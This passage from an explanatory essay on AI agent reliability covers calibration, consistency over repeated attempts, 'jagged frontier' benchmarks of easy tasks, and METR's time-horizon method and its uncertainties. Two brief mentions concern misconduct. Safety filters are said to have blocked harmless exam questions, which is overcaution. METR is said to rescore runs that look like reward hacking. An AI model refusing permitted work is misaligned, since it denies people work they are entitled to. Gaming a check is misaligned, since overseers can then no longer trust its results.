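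There is stronger evidence that agents are poor at telling which of their own answers are wrong. The most accurate agent on the tracker has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in five OpenAI models that had to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. The models succeeded on 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence didn't separate successes from failures. In this small sample, though, the more accurate agents were also more consistent.

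The Princeton results are also getting old. In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May. The team added these after the first version of the study and found GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Some later models do much better on repeated attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 12%, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% and had a pass^20 of 47%. GPT-6 Astra's higher accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because it ranked fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20. *APIFlow-Bench* found that frontier models lost only 2 to 4 points when they had to succeed five times instead of once, while GPT-5.4 mini lost 26. But not every strong model is consistent. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved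 94% of the tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* at least once but had a pass^20 of only 18%.

These newer results contradict any claim that consistency has stopped improving. They don't directly test the Princeton finding, because pass^k rises with accuracy and doesn't measure confidence, the effects of rewording, or harm. Running the Princeton tests on models from late 2026 would give stronger evidence.

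Rabanser and colleagues note that slower progress isn't necessarily slow, since extending their linear trend would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their expectation seems more plausible than a straight line, but two years of data on a changing set of models can't establish how long each tenfold reduction in failures takes.

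### How much reliability a use requires

The success rate an agent needs depends on how much a failure costs relative to what a success saves. If each success saves an amount *s* and each failure costs an amount *L*, using the agent pays off when its success rate is above *L*/(*L* + *s*). The agent needs to succeed more than 90% of the time if a failure costs nine times what a success saves, and more than 99.9% of the time if it costs 999 times as much.

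Having a person review the work lowers *L*, because the only loss from most mistakes is then the time spent fixing them. This is why programmers could adopt coding assistants that often made mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when nobody checks its work. They recount how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to refund him, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

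Rabanser and colleagues think agents doing high-stakes, unsupervised work need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. Aviation's target is stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms set a minimum for each reliability metric before testing and not combine the metrics into one score, so that a good result on one can't offset a dangerous result on another.

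People working alone don't meet such standards on many tasks either. They typically get a little over 90% of GAIA's questions right. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues gave each of the 136 original questions to four people, and all four were right on 86 of them (63%). That figure measures how often different people agree on the right answer, not how consistent one person would be over four attempts, so it isn't a human pass^4. Organisations that need fewer errors than one person would make add second signatures, checklists and audits, and they can add the same checks to an agent's work.

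Proving very high reliability takes far more testing than most benchmarks involve. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing 99.9% reliability therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and 99.999% takes about 300,000. The Princeton team's five runs of 26 airline tasks total 130 attempts, so even a perfect record would have been compatible with a failure rate as high as 2.3%. A company with 10,000 customer requests a day could collect 300,000 attempts in a month, but people would have to check the agent's work during that month.

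## Failures on tasks that people find easy

AI systems succeed at many tasks that people find hard and fail at some that people find easy. This affects how well their work gets checked, because people usually look hardest at the difficult parts. That habit works less well with AI systems than with human colleagues, since a person who can do hard sums can nearly always do easy ones.

Uneven ability is popularly called the "jagged frontier". The frontier is the boundary between the tasks a system can do and those it can't, and it is jagged because systems can do some tasks that only experts can do but fail at some that people find trivial. Kelly and colleagues trace the phrase to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 Harvard Business School working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that reports a field experiment on how AI affects knowledge workers' productivity and the quality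 of their work.

A model is uneven if it does well on some tasks and badly on others, and inconsistent if its results vary between attempts at the same task. A model that proves every theorem but always miscounts the keys on a ring is uneven but consistent, so its users need to know which tasks not to give it. If a model instead succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task, it is inconsistent but not uneven, and its users have to check everything or run each task more than once.

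GPT-6 Astra shows how strangely uneven AI ability can be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Very few people could solve even one of them. The model did about equally well on *Humanity's First Exam*, which most people find easy, getting 96.8% of single tries right.

### How Google's researchers chose the questions

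Kelly and colleagues started with elementary mistakes by newly released models that people had shared on social media. They expanded these into 500 trial questions and sorted the questions into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, putting lists in order and noticing that a question rests on a false premise. Then they wrote new questions, each testing one skill. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

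A question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a frontier model's failure on it would look absurd. The 321 questions that passed became "seeds". For each seed, the team wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but not the logic, and kept only those that at least one of seven models failed.

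The human testers were right only 80.3% of the time on the 315 seeds that had enough variants, although the writers had considered them all easy. Requiring at least three of four people to solve each seed removed 64 seeds, along with their variants. An audit for ambiguous questions and wrong answers removed another 115. That left 136 families of four questions each, or 544 questions in total. About 58% of the questions include an image, and Google's own Gemini generated most of these images.

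### Scores on one attempt and on sixteen

The table covers ten of the 18 models at their highest effort settings. It shows each model's single-try accuracy and the exam's main score, which is the chance of succeeding on all 16 attempts in a family. The last two columns give the main score separately for symbolic tasks, such as arithmetic, sorting and following formatting rules, and for vision tasks.

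| Model | Single try | All 16 | All 16, symbolic | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
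| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries must be correct. The gap widens mostly because small error rates compound over repeated tries. Anthropic's safety filters also lowered Opus 5.5's score by about 4 points by blocking some harmless questions.

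GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, fails on nearly the same questions every time. Giving it four tries at each question raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, which leaves about 2% of questions that it almost always gets wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improves from 68.7% to 83.6% with four tries, so it often gets a missed question right on another try. Retrying or taking a majority vote would therefore help Flash-Lite much more than Astra.

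These failures often depend on the particular picture or sentence, so a list of the skills a model has and lacks, such as counting, will miss many of them. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed only one and got the other three right on all six attempts. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three accounted for 11 in total. Anyone who had tested the models on only those three would have concluded that they had the skill.

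Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because the top models solved at least one question in nearly every family. That is a low bar, since one success in 16 attempts is enough. With its reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got only 37.9% of single tries right, yet it still met this standard in 89% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra does seem to lack the capability to solve the questions it never answers correctly, at least without tools.

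A few of these failures may be due to flaws in the exam. A language model marked the answers, and in an audit a second model judged that 3% of those marked wrong were possibly correct or defensible. Such answers could make up a larger share of the best model's few mistakes.

### Questions kept because a model had failed them

Keeping only questions that have fooled a model can greatly inflate the measured error rate. Suppose there are 10,000 easy questions, and that models fail 100 of them half the time and never fail the rest. Someone who asks questions at random will see an error rate of 0.5%. A researcher who keeps only questions that have fooled a model will draw them all from those 100 and measure an error rate of 50% when testing models on them again. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions this way, so their scores almost certainly exaggerate the error rates of ordinary use.

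The selection also distorts comparisons between old and new models. The team chose the questions partly because GPT-5.5 and a few other models of the time had failed them, which lowered those models' scores. GPT-5.5 got 84.5% of single tries right and GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8%, but that gap exaggerates the progress between them. Comparisons among models released after the questions were written, such as the two versions of Claude Fable, don't have this problem.

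People made silly mistakes too. A reviewer attributed 244 of their 248 wrong answers on the candidate seeds to the people rather than the questions. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Three of four also added or left out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

But people and models tended to fail on different tasks. Across all 315 candidate seeds, people did worst on symbolic tasks (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the seeds that remained in the exam, the 18 models averaged 98% on symbolic tasks and 83% on vision. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 skills by how well people did and again by how well models did. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, where −1 would mean the order was exactly reversed. Logical deduction was the hardest skill for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and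 reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models.

The way questions were selected could have produced some of this reversal. To fool a model with a text question, a writer may have to make it long and fiddly, which also makes it harder for people, but a picture of overlapping keys can fool a model and still be easy for people. If selection did have this effect, the correlation would be weaker in a random sample of easy tasks. The exam is still a practical warning that a person's sense of what is easy is a poor guide to where a model needs checking.

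### Pictures that need more than one look

Most of the exam's pictures need only one careful look, but *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks that need many looks. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 kinds of task with five images each. Some require the model to scan a whole picture, for example to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo. Others require it to follow a tangled rope from end to end and list the labels along the way, or to find every scrap of fabric whose outline matches a template.

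A program generated the geometry of each puzzle, so the researchers knew the exact answer. An image model then redrew the puzzle as a realistic photograph. The shapes and positions are random, so it is hard for a model to describe the image once and then work from that description, which will leave out details that the answer depends on.

Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per image. The best of six frontier models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%) and failed every item on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 3 items. Errors the image model made when redrawing the puzzles can't explain such low scores, because the people saw the same images and nearly always matched the answer key.

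One wrong label in a long list makes the whole answer wrong, but the models' answers weren't close to correct. When they had to trace a path and list what it passed, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and none completed a path correctly in 18 full runs of the benchmark. On counting tasks, they missed a larger share of the objects as the total grew. GPT-5.5, set to medium effort or higher, missed every real difference in two of the panel-comparison tasks.

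Moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting raised its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold. The model also scored 2.4% when the researchers sent the questions without the images, so the images gave it no measurable advantage when it didn't use reasoning.

Tools helped more. Zhang and colleagues tested three coding agents that could write programs to analyse the images, and these solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the items. They did best where a program could crop a template and compare it with other shapes. Each item took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the agents didn't detect their programs' errors. In one maze, a program misidentified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a path through it, and the agent accepted the path although the mistake was obvious in the drawing.

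All six models came out in July 2026 or earlier, so 10.6% may be out of date for the best current models. Models have since improved quickly at simpler pictures. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the chance of succeeding on all 16 attempts rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2, both released after July. It is not known whether that improvement carries over to tangled ropes, but running the newest models on the same 85 images would be an inexpensive way to find out.

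### Learning a game by playing it

Most people get better at an unfamiliar job by doing it. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests whether models improve in the same way. The group had models play Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Mastering the game can take a person dozens of playthroughs, but learning from those attempts comes naturally to people.

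Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good play, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision shouldn't be the main obstacle. The part used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. The models played it 10 or 30 times, with encouragement to take notes and learn from mistakes, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted.

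In July 2026, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs of a game, far below the 20 objectives one expert had reached. The models kept repeating a basic tactical error. Threats in the game make players lose cards from their deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round this way, which allowed about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than 8 rounds a day, while random play lost 3.5 cards per round. The models also tried few different decks, although a strong deck can score twice as much as a weak one.

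Even an experienced player's written advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was not the only problem. Epoch AI later wrote a more specific guide, which had a larger effect. Generality Labs, a company that Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, praised the game as a test but argued that the set-up did not bring out the models' full ability to learn.

The July finding was soon out of date. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. The comparison comes from a study in July and August in which 13 people with varying experience of the game completed a paid trial under conditions similar to the models'.

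Part of the jump came from one overpowered card. GPT-6 Astra exploited it to get a perfect score on over half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists that researcher's reports. Epoch AI then banned the card because it lets a player skip much of the planning that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Epoch AI acknowledges that using the card was legitimate and that the best human player had used it too. Models now play without the card, but the human scores date from before the ban, so the published comparison is somewhat unfair to the models.

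A high score doesn't prove that a model learned anything during the test, since it might have played well from the start. To tell these apart, Epoch AI compares a model's best score after eight practice playthroughs with its best score when it gets only two playthroughs in total. In July, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other frontier models gained 2 to 3. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

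Epoch AI's figures may overstate the gap in learning between the models and people. It measured human learning as the improvement from a person's first two playthroughs to the last two. The participants knew that the early ones wouldn't count, so they may have played them less seriously, which would exaggerate how much they learned. The reviewers of the transcripts saw no sign of this.

Models have improved similarly on other unfamiliar games. Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7%, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

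### Proposed explanations

Weak perception is the best-supported explanation for failures on pictures. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to misreading an image. The two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the visual share at 72% and agreed with the first on the cause in 84% of cases. People only spot-checked these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. More than half of the counting errors were small, with a single wrong element or a count that was off by one, and hidden or overlapping objects were a common source of mistakes.

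The effect of extra reasoning also suggests that models fail some of these tasks because they never take in the necessary details. More reasoning should help a model that has the right information and works carelessly, but it can't recover a detail the model missed. Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-attempt score on symbolic tasks rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, while its score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Averaged over the 18 models, higher effort added 28.5 points on tasks with strict instructions to follow and 1.9 points on counting objects. The effect varied considerably between models. On vision tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained about 20 points from higher effort and Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14, though each model's vision score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

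Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are weak at vision because they convert an image into a fixed sequence of numerical tokens once, before they start to reason, whereas a person keeps moving their eyes and checking. They add that a model may still be able to re-examine the image, because it can shift its attention among the tokens as it reasons. Results from different models also suggest that language models don't have to be weak at vision. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's 16-attempt score was only 8 points lower on questions with images than on those without, while Claude Fable 5.1's was 46 points lower.

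Another explanation is that models answer the familiar version of a question. A well-known riddle appears in the training data many times with the same answer, so when someone changes a key detail, the model may give the usual answer anyway. For example, if a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for all of them, the model may describe the classic series of crossings when one trip is enough. This kind of failure is famous because it looks foolish, but together with cases in which the model accepted a false premise, it accounted for only 8% of wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. The people who named a real treaty for an event that never happened made much the same mistake.

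The evidence for this cause is weaker, because it relies on a language model's reading of the failed answers. A direct test would compare a model's answers to the original riddle and the altered one. The exam's variants can't be used for this, because Kelly and colleagues designed all four questions in a family to keep the same logic.

Some failures fit neither explanation. In 132 of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and 111 of these involved the smallest and fastest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Larger models rarely do this, so using one is the simplest remedy for such tasks.

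The broadest explanation is that developers may concentrate training on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check automatically and quickly, such as calculations with known answers or code with tests. Developers can let a model attempt such tasks millions of times and reinforce whatever passes the check. Models trained mostly this way should become very good at mathematics and programming and improve more slowly elsewhere. Epoch AI took its July results as evidence that models remain "fairly limited by their training distributions". It thought that focused training could improve play at Earthborne Rangers and that AI companies probably hadn't made the game a priority. But Epoch AI inferred this from poor scores and had no access to the companies' training data.

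Verifiability can't fully explain these failures, because counting mugs is a verifiable task. The program behind ActiveVision can generate any number of puzzles with exact answers, so a developer could train a model on them much as it does on mathematics. If training explains the failures on pictures, developers must have chosen to train on other things, perhaps because customers pay more for working code than for solving visual puzzles. A developer could check this by training a model on thousands of generated puzzles and then testing it on ordinary photographs. If the model improved on both, lack of practice was probably a large part of the problem. If it improved only on the puzzles, the way the model takes in images would be the more likely cause.

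## Task length as a measure of ability

It is hard to say how capable a system is overall when it is strong at some tasks and weak at others. The time horizon avoids part of this difficulty by sorting tasks only by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. A score of 74% on Humanity's Last Exam is hard to relate to anything outside the exam, but most people have some idea of what an engineer can get done in four hours.

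Length is a plausible stand-in for difficulty because long tasks need many actions in sequence. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives exceptions in both directions, such as simple spatial puzzles that are hard for AI systems and jobs that they do quickly but that would take a person a very long time. A time horizon makes sense only if such exceptions are rare enough that success rates fall fairly steadily as tasks get longer.

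### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks of very different lengths. Its January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a larger collection named HCAST, and 5 machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. The shortest take a person about a second, and according to METR none takes more than 30 hours.

Professionals then do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary mean would be two and a half. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the paper's main authors, estimates that using the ordinary mean would raise the averages by about 25%. If a task has no successful attempts,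 a researcher estimates its length.

Next, the agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. METR reviewers check runs that look like reward hacking and rescore them if necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, METR assumes that

success rate = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, a computer finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed results most likely. Some tasks are close relatives of each other, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. Solving the equation for *t* gives the task length at which the model should succeed at any chosen rate *p*:

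*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

For example, take a model with a 50% horizon of 161 minutes and an 80% horizon of 31 minutes. At *p* = 0.8, the bracketed term is 1/4, so 31 = 161 × (1/4)^(1/*b*). Solving for *b* gives ln(4) / ln(161/31) = 1.386/1.647, or about 0.84.

With a slope of 0.84, the predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It drops from 50% at 161 minutes to 36% at 322 minutes, and is still 13% at almost 27 hours, ten times the 50% horizon. The model will also fail many tasks well below that horizon. For it to succeed four times in five, tasks need to be about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

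### Common misreadings

A four-hour time horizon means that an AI system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. People often misread it as meaning that the system can work unattended for four hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster and look fewer things up. A model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in an afternoon. The horizon also doesn't limit how long an agent can keep running, since an agent with a short horizon can spend days on many easy tasks.

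METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts would understand.

At its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an even stronger pattern across 26 models. 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or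 all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and the success rate depended only on the task's length. A user who learns which tasks a model can do will therefore get a success rate well above 50% near its horizon.

A manager also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, since some work needs a success rate far above 50%. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double automation. Even if a better model needs help half as often, its problems will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

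### Horizons at 99% success

For work that needs very high reliability, the natural measure is the 99% horizon. In the example above, the formula gives 161 × (1/99)^(1/0.84), which is about 0.68 minutes, or 41 seconds. So a model with a 50% horizon of nearly three hours could be highly reliable only on tasks that take a person under a minute.

Ord's model gives a different answer. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by *h*:

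success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

*p*-horizon = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

With the same 50% horizon of 161 minutes, the 99% horizon is now about 2.3 minutes.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 161 minutes | 161 minutes |
| 80% | 31 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 90% | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 41 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3 seconds | 14 seconds |

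Ord's model has only one adjustable number, so it can't match both the 161-minute and 31-minute figures. A Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study survival, generalises the model by letting the failure rate change during a task. Fitted to both points, it puts the 99% horizon at about 21 seconds. Three reasonable curves therefore give answers that differ by a factor of nearly seven.

We can't yet tell from the data which curve is right. Alexander Barry of METR tested several by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic did about equally well. Results on very long tasks might show whether Ord's model or the logistic fits better, because on tasks ten times as long as the horizon, Ord's model predicts a success rate of 0.1% and the logistic predicts 13%. But those results wouldn't establish the shape of the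 curve near a 99% success rate, which depends on rare failures at easy tasks.

Kwa estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, while METR's whole suite has 228. The share of broken or unfair tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, a perfect model would score 98% on even the shortest tasks, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

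Rare failures on short tasks distort the horizons that METR publishes. A logistic curve gets so close to 100% on these tasks that a few failures make the fitted slope gentler, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Barry tested this by changing every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12, while its 80% horizon was nearly twice as long, at over two hours.

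METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates come from the same two-parameter curve, and Kwa warns that they are not fully independent.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues attributed the seven-month doubling time mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and better tool use. In a later version, they estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

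In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and revised 53, often because they were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The first five estimates below come from that release, and METR added one for Opus 4.6 soon afterwards.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
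| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 includes METR's March 2026 correction. A mistake in the fitting procedure had flattened the curves, and fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller effects on older ones. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high.

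The new suite changed the estimated rate of growth as well.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2019 row combines results from the old and new suites, because METR didn't retest the oldest models. Since 2023, growth looks faster on the new suite mainly because GPT-4's horizon went down and GPT-5's went up by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which slightly changes the measured trend. The choice of starting year matters more than the choice of suite. Depending on the starting year, the same release gives a doubling time of 89 or 196 days, so it can be quoted to argue that progress is explosive or merely fast.

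By May 2026, models had become too capable for the suite to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figure usually given for that model, "at least 16 hours", is best read as a lower bound set by the limits of the test.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November using longer tasks, known as TH2. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, though models still fall short of people on tasks that need judgment. The doubling time is now 3.6 months. As a rough check, a 40-hour week is 7.5 times the January estimate for Opus 4.5, which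 makes nearly three doublings in under a year. The two horizons come from different task suites, but the growth between them roughly fits the new doubling time.

### The shortage of long tasks

A model's horizon is most uncertain when it is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, because there are few tasks there to show where the model's success rate falls to 50%. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in METR's results, often a factor of two in either direction.

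A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of RE-Bench problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%. Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, which would have been an obvious explanation for the higher scores. The model seems to be particularly good at optimisation problems like these.

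METR replies that the confidence intervals already account for this. METR produces them by repeatedly redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random and recalculating the horizon each time. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well on the same tasks, but he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

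This is a good reply to the objection that the chart gives false precision, though the people who share the chart seldom mention the intervals. It doesn't help with the newest models, for which an interval from 5 to 66 hours is too wide to tell us much. For this reason, Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Longer tasks are the remedy, and METR has now added some, but they are expensive to build and even more expensive to time.

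### Uncertain human times

The task lengths on the horizontal axis of METR's chart of success rates are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's judgement instead. Barry estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four.

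Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated their length. That inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. Barry tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. He also added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30%, but he couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

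METR's handling of failed attempts has the opposite effect. If an engineer gives up after six hours, the task probably takes similar engineers longer than that, but METR leaves the attempt out of the average. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Both have a point, and settling the question may require records of why each person stopped. The corrections are similar in size and work in opposite directions, so there is no strong reason to think the published horizons are far too high or far too low.

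Errors in the human times affect the long-run growth rate much less, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length by Kwa's estimate, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose the human times are right for the shortest tasks but become increasingly too short as tasks get longer, until the longest are off by a factor of two. The true range is then 14.3 doublings, and the estimated doubling time is wrong by only about 7%. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is consistent with this estimate.

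The same error distorts the growth rate more over a short period. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 16-hour horizon takes only four doublings, so an error that grows to a factor of two over that range would change the growth rate by a quarter. Most of the longest tasks have no timings, so their lengths are estimates. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in those estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. We should therefore be less confident that growth has accelerated than that it has been exponential since 2019.

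*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to avoid timing people on every new benchmark. It estimates each task's difficulty based on which models fail it, uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into time, and predicts the human time for the rest. This would be far cheaper, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for models take people a long time, which is one of the things timing people is supposed to test.

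### Unequal steps on the scale

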